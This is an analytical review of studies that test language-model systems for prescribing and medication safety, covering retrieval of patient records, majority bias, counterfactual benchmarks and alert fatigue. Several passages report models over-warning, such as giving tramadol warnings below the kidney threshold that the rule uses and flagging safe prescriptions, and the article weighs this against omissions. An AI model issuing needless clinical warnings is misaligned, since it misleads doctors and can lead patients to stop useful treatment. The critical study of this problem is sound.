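Omissions are harder to catch because a citation check goes through the sentences in an answer, and a missing warning has no sentence to check. This gap is serious, since omissions made up 76.6% of the harmful errors in NOHARM's 1,100 clinical cases, according to Fortune. If the bladder infection answer came with citations, every sentence could pass the check, because a guideline could fully support co-trimoxazole as a standard treatment, but the answer would still leave out the warfarin interaction. Many general texts omit safety facts, and if the cited source also omits the interaction,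 a reader who opens it will find no warning there either.

A better check would compare the patient with the people the source describes. For a trial, it would compare the patient's age, conditions and medicines with the entry criteria and the participants. The comparison will often be inconclusive, partly because an abstract may not list whom the trial excluded. If a trial included nobody on warfarin, its results neither support nor rule out the treatment for someone who takes it. In that case, a well-designed tool would report to the doctor that the evidence does not cover this patient, then search for a source on the interaction.

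The system can make such a check only if it has the patient's details. A doctor can type them into the search, but must first decide which ones matter and may leave out the one that changes the answer. Wong and colleagues suggest that systems could also search the patient's health record, so that even a two-word query about mastectomy would take the patient's history into account.

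## Retrieving the patient's record and similar patients

A health record contains many of the facts that a doctor might leave out of a search. Some designers add the patient's record to the question. Others show the model what doctors prescribed for similar patients, and the most elaborate system of this kind is also designed to infer the doctors' reasons.

### Adding the record to the question

Kabak, Laleci Erturkmen and colleagues (2026), in *FHIR-RAG-MEDS*, describe a system that answers doctors' questions from clinical guidelines. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources) is a standard format for exchanging health records, so the system can connect to any record software that supports it. It works in four steps:

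1. Software fetches the patient's recent conditions, medicines and observations, such as test results.
2. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, condenses them into a short summary.
3. The system adds the summary to the doctor's question and finds the four guideline passages that match best.
4. The same model writes an answer from the passages and the summary.

In the paper's example, a doctor asks how to approach drug treatment for "Patient X" without naming a disease. The summary adds that she is 85 and has high blood pressure, cognitive impairment and a history of injurious falls. With these details, the search can find advice on treating blood pressure in someone like her, for whom too strong a drug could cause another fall.

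A fact left out of the summary can't influence the search or the answer. Four passages may also be too few for a patient with six conditions. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found in *RxEval* that even leading models may overlook patient information stated in the prompt.

Physicians wrote 70 questions about fictional patients, along with reference answers. A language model scored the system's answers from 1 to 5, and three geriatricians rated them on the same scale.

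| Guideline | Llama 3.1 8B alone, automatic score | FHIR-RAG-MEDS, automatic score | FHIR-RAG-MEDS, physicians' rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dementia | 3.17 | 4.00 | 3.67 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 4.08 | 4.38 | 4.38 |
| High blood pressure | 3.35 | 4.45 | 4.45 |
| Sarcopenia (loss of muscle) | 3.91 | 4.36 | 4.36 |

The system scored higher than the same model without retrieval on all four guidelines. But the improvement could come entirely from the guidelines, because the study didn't test the model with the guidelines but without the patient's record. One sample question already states that the patient has diabetes and high blood pressure, which leaves little for the record to add. The physicians' ratings are also hard to interpret. The raters co-wrote the paper, and their averages match the automatic scores to two decimal places on three of the four guidelines, which would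 be very unlikely if the two were independent.

Kabak and colleagues acknowledge that they used no real patients. They argue that invented cases can cover unusual problems that an ordinary sample would rarely include. This is a good reason to use them, but the system's hardest job is probably summarising a long, untidy record, which 70 short scenarios hardly test.

### Copying from similar patients

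*TreatRAG* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) takes its evidence from past prescriptions instead of guidelines. It uses 431,231 admissions from MIMIC-IV, a public database of anonymised US hospital records. The system writes out each patient's diagnoses and prescriptions as text. For a new patient, it looks for past patients whose text shares the most words and short phrases, measured by Jaccard similarity. It usually keeps fewer than six patients, puts their diagnoses and prescriptions into the prompt, and asks the model what the new patient should receive.

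The score is F1, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of the suggested drugs that the doctor prescribed, and recall is the share of the prescribed drugs that the model suggested. If a doctor prescribed four drugs and the model suggests five, three of them correct, precision is 60%, recall is 75%, and F1 is 2 × 60 × 75 ÷ (60 + 75), or about 67%.

TreatRAG raised the F1 score of BioMistral, a medical language model, from 23% to 54%, and the scores of three other models by between 7 and 20 points. The models had to answer with standard codes for drug classes. Some of the improvement probably came from learning from the examples how to write valid codes, which would raise a model's score even if its choice of treatment were no better. Without examples, 73% of BioMistral's codes did not exist, compared with 33% when it could see them.

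The improvement was less consistent for unusual patients. Among patients with a diagnosis shared by fewer than 100 people in the database, BioMistral scored 27% with or without TreatRAG, while another model, BioGPT, rose from 14% to 33%. Liu and colleagues describe TreatRAG as an early-stage system and leave guidelines, drug interaction checks and expert review to future work.

### Majority bias

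Similar patients are a poor guide when the current patient differs from them in a way that matters for the prescription. Huh, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *PACE-RAG*, call the resulting error majority bias, in which the model repeats the most frequent prescription among the retrieved patients without identifying why it was prescribed.

Suppose a clinic has ten patients with type 2 diabetes, high blood pressure and high cholesterol, who all need a second diabetes drug. Nine take pioglitazone. The tenth also has heart failure, which rules out pioglitazone, so this patient takes empagliflozin, which treats both diabetes and heart failure. In the table, each patient in turn is the new patient, and the other nine are retrieved as similar patients.

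| New patient | What the other nine take | Majority choice | Doctor's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the nine without heart failure | 8 pioglitazone, 1 empagliflozin | Pioglitazone | Pioglitazone |
| The one with heart failure | 9 pioglitazone | Pioglitazone | Empagliflozin |

A system that copies the majority agrees with the doctor on nine of the ten patients but gives the tenth a drug that patient must not have. This error can't be detected from a similarity score that counts each diagnosis equally, because heart failure then has the same weight as high cholesterol. The tenth patient shares three of four diagnoses with the others, so the similarity is 0.75.

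A language model could still notice the heart failure and reject the majority's choice, but there is some evidence that models rely on the retrieved cases. In a test on Parkinson's disease records, Huh and colleagues gave TreatRAG's similar patients to Qwen3-8B, a small model from Alibaba. Recall rose from 76% to 85%, but precision fell from 81% to 72%. The model suggested more drugs, and a larger share of them were drugs the patient's doctor had not prescribed.

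### PACE-RAG's four stages on one patient

PACE-RAG is meant to correct this by searching for one symptom at a time and identifying the drugs doctors added because of it. Before the four main stages, the model drafts a prescription from the current note and up to three earlier visits.

One of the paper's patients has parkinsonism (symptoms like those of Parkinson's disease), a past stroke, high blood pressure and a low platelet count, which makes bleeding more likely. The clinic has prescribed amantadine, a Parkinson's drug, at each of the last three visits. The patient also takes aspirin and a blood pressure medicine from elsewhere, and reports that one leg still feels numb. Huh and colleagues report the final answer for this patient but not the intermediate results, so the first three steps below are based on the system's instructions.

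1. **Retrieval.** The model copies up to two phrases from the note that describe new, worsening or unresolved problems. The numb leg qualifies, whereas "parkinsonism" alone is too broad. For each phrase, the system retrieves up to seven past patients with closely matching notes. If the patient is stable, the model should return no phrases.
2. **Tendency analysis.** The model reads those cases and lists only the drugs that doctors newly added for the numbness. If no case clearly shows one, the list stays empty.
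3. **Refinement.** The model keeps the amantadine, because the patient already takes it. Any other drug in the draft survives only if it is on the list from stage 2.
4. **Summary.** The model explains the result. It recommends continuing amantadine because the patient is stable, and adds that doctors use the drug in similar cases for dyskinesia and "off-period" symptoms.

The recommendation agrees with the clinic's earlier prescriptions, but the explanation fits a different patient. Dyskinesia (involuntary movements) and off periods are mostly complications of levodopa, the main Parkinson's drug, and the three earlier visits list no levodopa. The system took the reference fact about amantadine from other people's records.

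The answer also does not account for the comorbidities. Aspirin adds to the bleeding risk from a low platelet count, but the summary mentions both without connecting them. The answer gives no dose, which matters because the kidneys clear amantadine and the note includes no kidney test. A version of the system that retrieved guidelines instead of patients recommended the same drug and omitted the same points.

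The four stages also would not reliably protect the diabetic patient with heart failure. Stage 2 records the drugs that doctors added, but not the ones they deliberately avoided. If the search phrase were "type 2 diabetes", pioglitazone would probably be on the list and could pass stage 3.

### How much PACE-RAG adds

Huh and colleagues tested the system on two sets of records. The first came from a hospital in South Korea and, after exclusions, covered 330 people with Parkinson's disease. The system retrieved from the records of 266 of them and was tested on 767 visits by the other 64. The second was MIMIC-IV, with 1,094 test admissions. The MIMIC-IV input listed diagnoses and past drug classes, so it had no numeric value for checking an applicability condition such as an eGFR below 30. The table gives F1 scores with Qwen3-8B.

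| Method | Parkinson's records | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 75.6% | 34.2% |
| With guidelines | 69.7% | 27.5% |
| With TreatRAG | 74.9% | 41.1% |
| With MedReflect, where the model questions its own draft | 73.1% | 37.7% |
| With PACE-RAG | 80.8% | 47.2% |
| The patient's previous medicines, copied unchanged | 80.1% | 40.6% |

PACE-RAG beat every other method that used a model. But on the Parkinson's records it was less than one point better than copying the patient's previous medicines, which needs no model. When the researchers used Llama 3.1 8B instead of Qwen3-8B, PACE-RAG scored 76.3% and 36.9%, below copying on both sets.

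Copying does well because prescriptions for long-term illness rarely change from one visit to the next. A prescriber needs help mainly when prescriptions should change, and PACE-RAG was very weak at identifying those changes. On the Parkinson's records, it kept 99.85% of the drugs that doctors continued, removed 1.39% of those they stopped and added 0.90% of those they started. The model alone removed 18.75% and added 5.43%. On MIMIC-IV, PACE-RAG removed 7.78% of the stopped drugs. The model alone removed 59.92%, but it also removed about half of the drugs that doctors continued.

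The instructions partly explain this. The paper describes a rule for removing a drug when the notes document a side effect or contraindication, but the printed prompt for stage 3 tells the model to keep every current drug. Under that prompt, a patient who developed heart failure while taking pioglitazone would stay on it.

To answer the criticism that PACE-RAG mostly copies, Huh and colleagues removed the instruction to keep current drugs, and the scores hardly changed. They also tried copying the old prescription and letting a model adjust it, or adding drugs from retrieved patients, but none of these shortcuts matched the full system. The table shows how changing one part at a time affected F1.

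| Change to PACE-RAG | Parkinson's records | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.8% | 47.2% |
| No tendency analysis | 79.2% | 40.9% |
| A broad search phrase, such as "Parkinson's disease" | 79.2% | 40.0% |
| Random patients instead of similar ones | 79.1% | 44.8% |
| No order to keep current drugs | 80.7% | 47.5% |

The reply is reasonable for MIMIC-IV, where tendency analysis and specific search phrases each raised the score by six or seven points. It is much weaker for the Parkinson's records, where replacing the similar patients with random ones lowered the score by less than two points. Even on MIMIC-IV, it is unclear why PACE-RAG did better than copying, since it correctly added only 1.54% of new drugs.

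PACE-RAG also depends on a recent medication history. For Parkinson's visits without one, its F1 was under 3%, compared with 36% for TreatRAG. The paper doesn't test PACE-RAG separately on patients whose comorbidity reverses the usual choice, so it is unknown whether it reduces majority bias where that bias does the most harm.

### Agreement with past prescriptions as a measure

All these F1 scores treat the doctor's prescription as the right answer. Doctors' choices reflect a lot about the patient, including things nobody wrote down, but they are not always right, as the doctors' doses in Tezcan's warfarin study showed. *Beyond Binary Audits* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which Black patients in emergency departments were almost 40% less likely than white patients to receive any painkiller, and a model that reproduced this pattern would score well for it.

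F1 also counts justified disagreement with the doctor as an error. Giving Qwen3-8B guidelines lowered its F1 on both sets of records. Huh and colleagues suggest that long guideline passages distract the model, which is plausible for such a small one. But some of the drop could come from cases where the guideline was right and the doctor was wrong.

The records are also incomplete. A prescription shows what a doctor ordered, but not whether the patient took the drug or stopped a week later because of side effects. The record also leaves out medicines from other clinics unless someone mentions them in a note, as happened with the aspirin above. A system that copies an old medicine list can therefore match the next prescription exactly even though both are out of date.

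Averages work well when the goal is to predict what doctors usually do. *Tabular Population Priors as Structured Retrieval for EHR Medication Set Prediction* (Agarwal, Ghaffari and colleagues, 2026) replaced PACE-RAG's similar patients with a table of how often each condition and drug class occurred together in past admissions. In its set-up, F1 on MIMIC-IV rose from 30.3% to 33.8%. The paper reasonably concludes that the table needs less computation and is easier to audit. But a table of pairs cannot represent the rule "pioglitazone for diabetes, unless there is heart failure", which involves two conditions at once, so majority bias could increase even as the score rises.

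In *Retrieval-Augmented Framework for LLM-Based Clinical Decision Support*, Garza, Kotal and colleagues (2025) used a more lenient measure for painkiller prescribing in a Baltimore emergency department. A suggestion counted as valid if it matched the doctor's choice or if a sufficiently similar past patient had received it. Their system scored 82% on this measure and 61% on exact matches. The lenient measure allows for cases where two drugs are both reasonable. But it would also count pioglitazone as valid for the patient with heart failure if the software rated any of the other nine patients as similar enough. Garza and colleagues do recommend retrieving varied cases, so that the model does not repeat a single treatment pattern.

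Expert review avoids some of these problems. Parkinson's specialists compared answers from PACE-RAG and the guideline version on 30 cases, without knowing which was which. They rated PACE-RAG better or tied overall in 70% of comparisons and preferred the guideline version in the other 30%. Huh and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge each change of medicine. It found 5.1% of PACE-RAG's changes to be unsupported removals, compared with 32.4% of TreatRAG's. This test doesn't count drugs that a system should have stopped, so a system that almost never stops a drug will do well on it.

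## A benchmark that changes one fact about the patient

Agreement with a doctor's prescription doesn't show which facts about the patient a model used. If a model warns against a drug for someone with failing kidneys, it may have compared the patient's kidney test result with the drug's threshold, or it may give everybody the same warning. Counterfactual pairs can distinguish these possibilities. Each pair has two versions of a case that differ in one fact about the patient, and that fact changes the correct answer. *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, published by Hou and colleagues in August 2026, describes MedPIC-Bench, a benchmark built around such pairs.

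### From a published rule to a pair of questions

The rules come from four sources. Two cover drugs in pregnancy: the pregnancy information on US labels and an Australian government database. The Beers Criteria list drugs that are potentially inappropriate for older people, and the KIDs List does the same for children. Hou and colleagues kept only recommendations that depend on a stated fact about the patient, such as age, kidney function or another medicine. They turned these into questions in four steps:

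1. A language model drafts a record of each rule, with the drug, the population, the applicability condition, the recommended action and any exceptions.
2. People check every field against the original source and finalise the record.
3. Scripts write questions from the finished records. The wrong options are drugs that do not trigger the rule in that patient, and some questions include "None of the above".
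4. Experts check each question against its rule. They discard it if, for example, the answer is incomplete or the changed fact does not produce a real contrast.

Reviewers initially agreed on whether a question was valid 85.3% of the time. They discussed the rest and dropped any they could not resolve.

The benchmark has 284 fixed questions, which ask what a rule recommends for one patient, and 183 counterfactual questions, which change the fact that the rule depends on. The questions include 89 linked pairs. Both questions in a pair offer the same drugs, and the other details of the case stay the same where possible. A model answers each question separately and gets no hint that another version exists.

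Every answer can therefore be traced to a published rule, but only the answer based on that rule counts as correct. References can disagree, as the BNF and a manufacturer did about amitriptyline, so a model that had learned a more cautious threshold from another source would lose marks.

### A kidney threshold the patient does not meet

One rule concerns immediate-release tramadol, an opioid painkiller. Older adults need a lower dose if their creatinine clearance, an estimate of kidney function, is below 30 mL/min. The question describes a 73-year-old man with chronic back pain and a clearance of 52 mL/min. It asks which of four painkillers requires a lower dose because of his kidney function, and the correct answer is none of them.

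Lingshu-32B, a medical model, mentioned the clearance of 52 and wrote that "None of the above" was correct. It then wrote that patients with moderate kidney impairment need less tramadol, to stop the drug building up, and gave tramadol as its final answer. It used a general concern about kidneys in place of a rule with an exact threshold. The concern sounds relevant because the man's kidney function is reduced, though not by enough for the rule to apply.

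Activation means applying a safety rule when its condition is met, and deactivation means withdrawing the rule when it is not. The next table adds an invented patient who is identical to this one except for a clearance of 25, and shows how three invented models would do on the pair.

| How the model answers | Clearance 25: tramadol needs a lower dose | Clearance 52: no drug does | Single answers right | Pairs right |
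|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always warns about tramadol | Right | Wrong | 50% | 0% |
| Never warns about tramadol | Wrong | Right | 50% | 0% |
| Compares the clearance with 30 | Right | Right | 100% | 100% |

The first two models ignore the patient's kidney function and still get half the individual answers right. Their pair accuracy is zero, because a pair counts only if both answers are correct.

### Scores for 28 models

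Hou and colleagues tested 12 medical models, nine openly available general models, and seven models they class as proprietary. The table gives the averages and some individual scores.

| Model | Fixed questions | Counterfactual questions | Activation | Deactivation | Pairs right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 28 | 63.6% | 45.1% | 57.7% | 37.1% | 20.0% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 87.7% | 69.9% | 74.6% | 77.9% | 48.3% |
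| GPT-5 | 83.5% | 63.4% | 70.4% | 61.8% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.2% | 52.5% | 63.4% | 42.6% | 29.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.6% | 48.1% | 62.0% | 35.3% | 21.3% |
| MedGemma-27B | 67.6% | 51.4% | 76.1% | 32.4% | 23.6% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 44.7% | 33.3% | 53.5% | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| HealthGPT-Pro-4B | 37.7% | 33.3% | 36.6% | 41.2% | 11.2% |

Every model did worse on the counterfactual questions, by an average of 18.5 points. Some of this gap may arise because the two sets contain different questions, rather than because a fact was changed. For example, thresholds for the week of pregnancy occur only in the fixed set. A model can also have a small gap because it does badly on both sets, as HealthGPT-Pro-4B did, with the smallest gap of 4.3 points.

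The comparison between activation and deactivation is better evidence because it can be made within pairs. In 67 of the pairs, a rule applies to one patient and not to the other. When a model got only one of these two patients right, it was more than twice as likely to be the patient who needed the warning as the one who didn't. Overall, 25 of the 28 models did better at activation than at deactivation. The midpoint of the average model's activation and deactivation scores is 47.4%, slightly below the 50% for the invented model that always warns. The comparison is harsh because the invented model never picks the wrong drug, but it suggests that the average model gained little from the patient's details.

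Gemini-3.1-Pro, the best model, is one of the three exceptions. It was slightly better at deactivation than at activation, and it got 43 of the 89 pairs right. Hou and colleagues read its answers and think it succeeded by tying each judgment to the rule's condition.

Models' average accuracy on counterfactual questions varied widely with the type of fact: 84.5% for pregnancy, 51.5% for kidney or dose thresholds, 39.1% for drug interactions and 30.0% for rules triggered by another condition. Pregnancy is a yes-or-no fact with well-known warnings. Rules triggered by another condition, where models did worst, matter most for patients with several conditions.

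### Mentioning a fact without using it

When models failed a deactivation question, 85.6% of their answers mentioned the changed fact, but 69.8% still kept the same choice of medicine. Hou and colleagues conclude that the models have difficulty controlling when a rule applies, not recalling the risk.

This is probably right for some of the failures, including the tramadol answer, where the model reached the correct conclusion and then abandoned it. But the prompt asked for a brief rationale, and repeating details of the case is an easy way to begin one, so mentioning a fact is weak evidence that the model used it. The tramadol question also doesn't state the threshold for lowering the dose. A model that had learned a false threshold of 60 would mention the clearance of 52, recommend a lower dose and be reasoning correctly from a false rule. That failure would come from missing knowledge,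 like those that gaps in drug texts may cause. Stating the threshold in the question would separate the two explanations.

The paper's proposed remedy is for a model to attach each warning to the condition that triggers it and check that condition again before answering. This would help with the tramadol answer, but not if the model already had the wrong threshold.

### Medical models and general models

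Medical models averaged 38.3% on the counterfactual questions, compared with 45.5% for general models and 56.2% for proprietary ones. Model size probably explains much of the difference. Seven of the 12 medical models have 8 billion parameters or fewer, compared with one of the nine general models.

A fairer comparison is between two models from Google's Gemma family, MedGemma-27B, which has extra medical training, and Gemma-3-27B. The medical version got 23.6% of pairs right and the general version 5.6%. The medical version scored 22.6 points higher on activation and 22.1 points higher on deactivation, so the gap between the two was almost unchanged. This offers little support for Hou and colleagues' suggestion that specialisation may reinforce familiar links between drugs and risks.

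In *Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk*, Doshi (2026) also found that medical training does not guarantee safer answers. The study compared three small medical models with three small general ones on 200 real patient questions. Three other language models scored the answers from 0 to 5 for risky language, such as instructions to stop a drug. All six models averaged between 1.24 and 1.43. Two of the medical models made more overconfident claims than their general counterparts but fewer risky mentions of high-alert medicines. However, the scoring models agreed least on these two categories, so the overall similarity is more reliable than the differences.

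### Short cases, strict marking and older models

MedPIC-Bench uses invented patients, each described in a few lines that include the decisive fact. A model working from a full patient profile would have to find that fact first. The researchers acknowledge that the cases also leave out uncertainty, local guidance and patients' preferences.

An answer is marked correct only if it contains exactly the right set of options, so an answer that includes the dangerous drug and one harmless drug scores the same as one that leaves out the dangerous drug. The activation and deactivation scores also appear to be based on about 70 questions each, so one question is worth roughly 1.5 points and small differences between models mean little.

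The main reason for caution is that the 28 models are old and include none of today's leading ones. Deactivation scores can improve quickly, as they did from 27.9% for Gemini-2.5-Pro to 77.9% for Gemini-3.1-Pro. Newer models don't always do better, since GPT-5.2 did worse than GPT-5 on every measure in the table. Still, the averages include many small models, so they probably make the problem look worse than it is in the best current ones.

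Two later studies point to related weaknesses, though neither is about drugs. In *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, Zeng and Zhang (2026) asked models to estimate the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They then changed the patient's breathing measurements. Strong evidence of worsening raised the main model's estimate by 45.2 points on average, while equally strong evidence of improvement lowered it by 25.6. Part of this difference arose because an estimate that is already low can't fall far. After the researchers adjusted for this, the difference was smaller for moderate and strong evidence and slightly reversed for weak evidence.

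The model's new estimate also depended on the previous estimate in its prompt. When Zeng and Zhang raised that previous estimate from 10% to 90% and kept the patient's data the same, the new estimate rose by 26.2 points. A model could therefore keep repeating a warning after the reason for it has gone. But the main model, Qwen3-8B, was small and barely better than chance at predicting who would need a ventilator, so better models may not behave the same way.

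*MamaReason* (2026) tested diagnosis on 217 pairs, each made up of an original case and a changed version. A model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, got both right in 138 pairs (63.6%). In another 42 pairs, it got the original right and the changed version wrong. The 63.6% score is higher than any in MedPIC-Bench, but the tasks are too different to compare directly.

### Whether an unneeded warning is the safer mistake

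A missed contraindication can kill a patient, while an unnecessary warning may take a doctor only a minute. This is often true for a single warning about a dangerous drug, so one could argue that models ought to be better at activation.

It doesn't excuse the scores above, though, because the average model also failed 42.3% of the activation questions. Caution and accuracy weren't in conflict, since Gemini-3.1-Pro had the best deactivation score and the second-best activation score.

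Unneeded warnings also cause harm when they lead someone to stop or reduce a useful treatment. Doshi cites a study of people taking direct oral anticoagulants, the newer alternatives to warfarin. Patients normally had 1.0 clots that blocked a blood vessel per 100 patient-years, compared with 21.6 when they interrupted treatment. People who interrupt treatment may be at higher risk for other reasons, but those reasons alone can't easily explain a twentyfold difference.

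The evidence on needlessly low doses is weaker. Doctors sometimes make the same mistake as the models. *Apixaban outcomes in atrial fibrillation patients with a single-dose reduction criterion* followed 1,944 Korean patients who met only one criterion for a lower dose of the anticoagulant apixaban. The drug's label requires more than one, but 51% of the patients received the lower dose anyway. After a year, the rates of stroke and major bleeding did not differ significantly between the two doses, but both events were so rare that the study could have missed a large difference.

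*Comparative effectiveness and safety of off-label underdosed direct oral anticoagulants* (Mongkhon, Singkham and colleagues, 2025) pooled observational studies of Asian patients. Those on needlessly low doses had 17% more strokes and other blocked arteries than those on the recommended dose, a result on the edge of statistical significance. They also had 27% more bleeding inside the skull. A lower dose of an anticoagulant is very unlikely to cause the extra bleeding, so doctors had probably given it to frailer patients, which could also explain some of the strokes. An earlier meta-analysis, *Clinical consequences of off-label reduced dosing of non-vitamin K antagonist oral anticoagulants* (2023), found no significant difference in strokes, bleeding or deaths.

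It is therefore uncertain how much harm these low doses do. But the only reason to give them is to reduce bleeding, and none of the three studies found that they did so compared with the recommended dose.

Benchmarks can measure inaction as a separate harm. The NOHARM benchmark, from *First, do NOHARM* (2025), includes a "do nothing" option for this purpose. In *IatroBench* (2026), all six models tested had higher average scores for harm by omission than for harm by what they recommended. But an omission can be a missing warning as well as a missing treatment, so these results don't show which mistake is worse.

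### Alerts that doctors override

Unneeded warnings also lead people to stop reading warnings. Hospitals have seen this for decades, because prescribing software shows an alert whenever an order matches a rule about interactions, allergies or kidney function.

Bauer, Busse and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts*, studied the alerts for 160 patients at a German university hospital. Pharmacists checked 647 of the 1,799 alerts, mainly those marked as severe. They found that 82.7% of the checked alerts had correct content, but only 19.6% of the correct ones were relevant to the patient. For example, one alert correctly warned that the blood pressure drug candesartan and the diuretic spironolactone can together raise potassium, but the pharmacists rated it as not relevant if the patient's potassium was normal. That standard may be a little strict,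 since potassium can rise later, but most of the alerts would be useful only under a very different standard.

The alerts also missed many problems. Of the 244 changes or checks the pharmacists proposed to doctors, 158 came from their own review of the patient, not from an alert.

Doctors respond by dismissing most alerts. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) estimated that they override 79.8% of drug interaction alerts, with rates in individual studies from 55.4% to 95.7%. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed studies in which they overrode 74.4% to 97.1% of kidney alerts.

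Many overrides of drug interaction alerts are correct. In *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*, doctors at a teaching hospital overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about very severe interactions. Pharmacists reviewed overrides and found reason to make a recommendation in only 3.2% of those they reviewed. Some false alarms occurred because the software didn't use facts about the patient, such as an ECG that would have shown whether a drug's effect on heart rhythm was a concern.

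A doctor who is used to false alarms may also dismiss a real one. Poly and colleagues report 16.5 adverse drug events per 100 alerts that doctors wrongly overrode, compared with 2.74 per 100 that they rightly overrode. These figures show that some alerts deserved attention, but not that false alarms caused doctors to dismiss them. O'Sullivan and colleagues reviewed 44 studies, of which only five measured what happened to patients.

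A language model that is good at deactivation could help by removing alerts that don't apply to the patient, but one that mentions the patient's potassium and still repeats the warning would add another irrelevant alert.

### Asking the model which fact would change its answer

MedPIC-Bench changes one fact about the patient and checks whether the model's answer changes accordingly. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) instead asked models to find the fact to change. Six models each answered 150 questions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The researchers then picked one of the other options, and the model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make that option correct. The model then answered the rewritten question.

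One question asks for the first dose of heparin, a fast-acting anticoagulant, for a 50 kg man with a suspected clot in the lungs. The drug spreads through 60 mL of fluid per kilogram of body weight, and the target concentration is 0.5 units per mL, so the dose is 60 × 50 × 0.5 = 1,500 units. When asked to make 3,000 units the right answer, MedGemma-27B changed the man's weight to 100 kg, which doubles the dose. The model used the patient's weight correctly, but the task was easy because the question supplies the formula and weight is the only fact about the man in that formula.

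Only 228 of the 900 attempts (25.3%) were valid. MedGemma did best, with 63.3% valid changes and 87.1% accuracy on the original questions. A DeepSeek model had 81.6% accuracy, but only 10.0% of its changes were valid. In more than half of the failures, the model made a change that left its answer the same. For example, GPT-4o mini changed the sex of a patient with inflamed bowels from male to female, which had no bearing on the diagnosis.

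The low success rate partly reflects the design. The researchers always chose the first option that differed from the model's answer, whether or not a small change to the case could make that option correct. Changing a case from one bowel disease to another may require several new test results, and the study counted changes to several details as failures. No clinician checked the results. GPT-4o mini, one of the six models tested, judged whether the change was plausible in 837 of the 900 attempts.

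The study also tested for the opposite error, changing an answer when the medical facts stay the same. Adding a sentence about the patient's race and sex changed 20.3% of answers. Some of these sentences contradicted the case, as when "a 45-year-old white male" preceded a description of a 25-year-old woman. The medical models ran on a setting that makes their answers vary between runs, so some answers would probably have changed without the added sentence.

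## Benchmarks that give the model a full patient profile

Some benchmarks give the model a patient profile longer than MedPIC-Bench's short cases, or part of a real record. Most facts in these profiles and records are irrelevant to any one prescription. Another benchmark rewards the model for asking about facts it doesn't have.

### Exam questions

Early medical benchmarks were mostly collections of exam questions. *MoveBench* (2026) describes MedQA and MedMCQA, two of the best known, as tests of factual accuracy and clinical knowledge. A typical MedQA question describes a patient in a paragraph and offers several answers, one of which is right. Examiners include nearly every detail to support the right answer or rule out a wrong one.

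A high score shows that a model has learned a lot of medicine and can apply it to facts that someone else has selected. It is weaker evidence that the model can reason well about a patient with a long record. If an exam question mentions poor kidney function, the kidneys usually matter to the answer, so a model could do well by treating every abnormal result as important. Doing the same with a real record would cause frequent false alarms. An exam question also gives the model no chance to request missing facts.

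These exams no longer distinguish between the best models. *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025) described the traditional benchmarks as saturated, and OpenEvidence got a perfect score on MedQA a year later.

### MedGuardBench: a man on warfarin and aspirin

*MedGuardBench* (Khosravi, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes 5,001 invented cases covering 87 common drugs. Each case combines a proposed prescription with a patient profile of 20 fields, including age, weight, chronic conditions, allergies, kidney and liver function, current medicines and recent meals. The model must decide whether the prescription is safe for the patient and which of 17 risks apply, such as bleeding or a drug interaction. A prescription counts as safe only if none of the 17 risks applies.

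Anthropic's Claude wrote the cases from two drug databases. Its instructions ruled out safe cases in which the patient had nothing wrong, because a model could learn from them that any abnormality means danger. About half the safe cases are near misses, which look risky but are not.

The paper's example is a 72-year-old man with atrial fibrillation and osteoarthritis. He takes warfarin, the heart drug metoprolol and 325 mg of aspirin a day, and the proposed prescription is warfarin at 5 mg a day. The prescription is unsafe because aspirin adds to warfarin's bleeding risk, so the correct labels are "drug–drug interaction" and "bleeding". Doctors sometimes combine the two drugs deliberately, for example after fitting a heart stent, but this profile contains no such reason. A good model should also dismiss the man's shellfish allergy and mildly reduced kidney function.

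The case is easier than its 20 fields suggest because the model doesn't have to find the aspirin in the profile. The prompt ends with a question about safety that mentions both the warfarin and the aspirin. The profile also has no field for the patient's INR, which is needed to tell whether 5 mg of warfarin is the right dose.

### Removing and swapping the profile

Khosravi and colleagues trained two versions of each of six models, one with the patient's full details and one with only the diagnosis, drug, dose, duration and symptoms. For the man on warfarin, the limited details were atrial fibrillation, 5 mg a day and a sore knee, with no mention of aspirin. The researchers then tested both versions on 729 cases about 11 drugs that were not in the training data.

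The versions with patient details were 12 to 20 percentage points more accurate than those without. Their false alarm rates, the share of safe prescriptions they flagged as unsafe, were 12 to 40 points lower. The versions without patient details caught most unsafe prescriptions, but only by flagging many safe ones.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the value of the profile. Both versions learned from the same written explanations, so the version without patient details had to learn to cite facts it couldn't see, such as the aspirin. Khosravi and colleagues accept that training this version on explanations that use only the information it receives might close part of the gap.

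A second experiment changed only the profile that a finished model saw during the test. The table gives the results for Qwen3-4B, a small model, before and after training on the benchmark.

| Profile shown | Untrained: accuracy | Untrained: false alarms | Trained: accuracy | Trained: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The patient's own | 82.3% | 10.0% | 87.4% | 24.6% |
| Blank | 81.2% | 18.9% | 72.3% | 57.4% |
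| Another patient's | 61.8% | 47.1% | 66.7% | 64.0% |

The trained model raised more false alarms than the untrained one, even with the right profile, but it caught 98.4% of unsafe prescriptions, while the untrained one caught 75.2%.

Khosravi and colleagues conclude that untrained models make little use of the profile, because blanking it barely changed their accuracy. But accuracy may have barely changed because the sentence asking the question seems to have stayed in the prompt, and in cases like the warfarin one, that sentence already gives the decisive fact. The untrained model must also have used the profile to some extent, because replacing it with another patient's profile lowered accuracy by 20 points.

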